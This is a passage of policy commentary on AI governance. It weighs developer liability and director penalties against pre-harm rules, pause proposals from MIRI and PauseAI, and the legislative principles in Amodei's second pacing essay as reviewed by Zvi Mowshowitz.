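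Ramakrishnan's 2026 article gives the most detailed plan for making liability and oversight support each other. Legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that failed to investigate or disclose an accident, or that had not hired independent investigators. After some catastrophes, they could also make directors pay personally if the company had skipped a precaution that a comparable competitor used. Directors usually have less money than the company, but they would have much more to lose than they do now. Ramakrishnan still doubts that any of this would be enough without rules that apply before harm occurs.

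The administration's policy offers much less to people who want a pause. MIRI and the campaign group PauseAI want governments to stop companies from training more capable models, while Sacks and Bessent left that decision to the companies. The policy also falls well short of the plan Yudkowsky thought might help, because it has no charge for near misses and no worldwide enforcement.

Amodei's second essay on slowing down returned to rules that apply before harm. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed it in December in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, which discusses five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Liability is not among them. A speed limit would target foom directly, and a regulator could enforce it against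 a developer that had no money left to lose.
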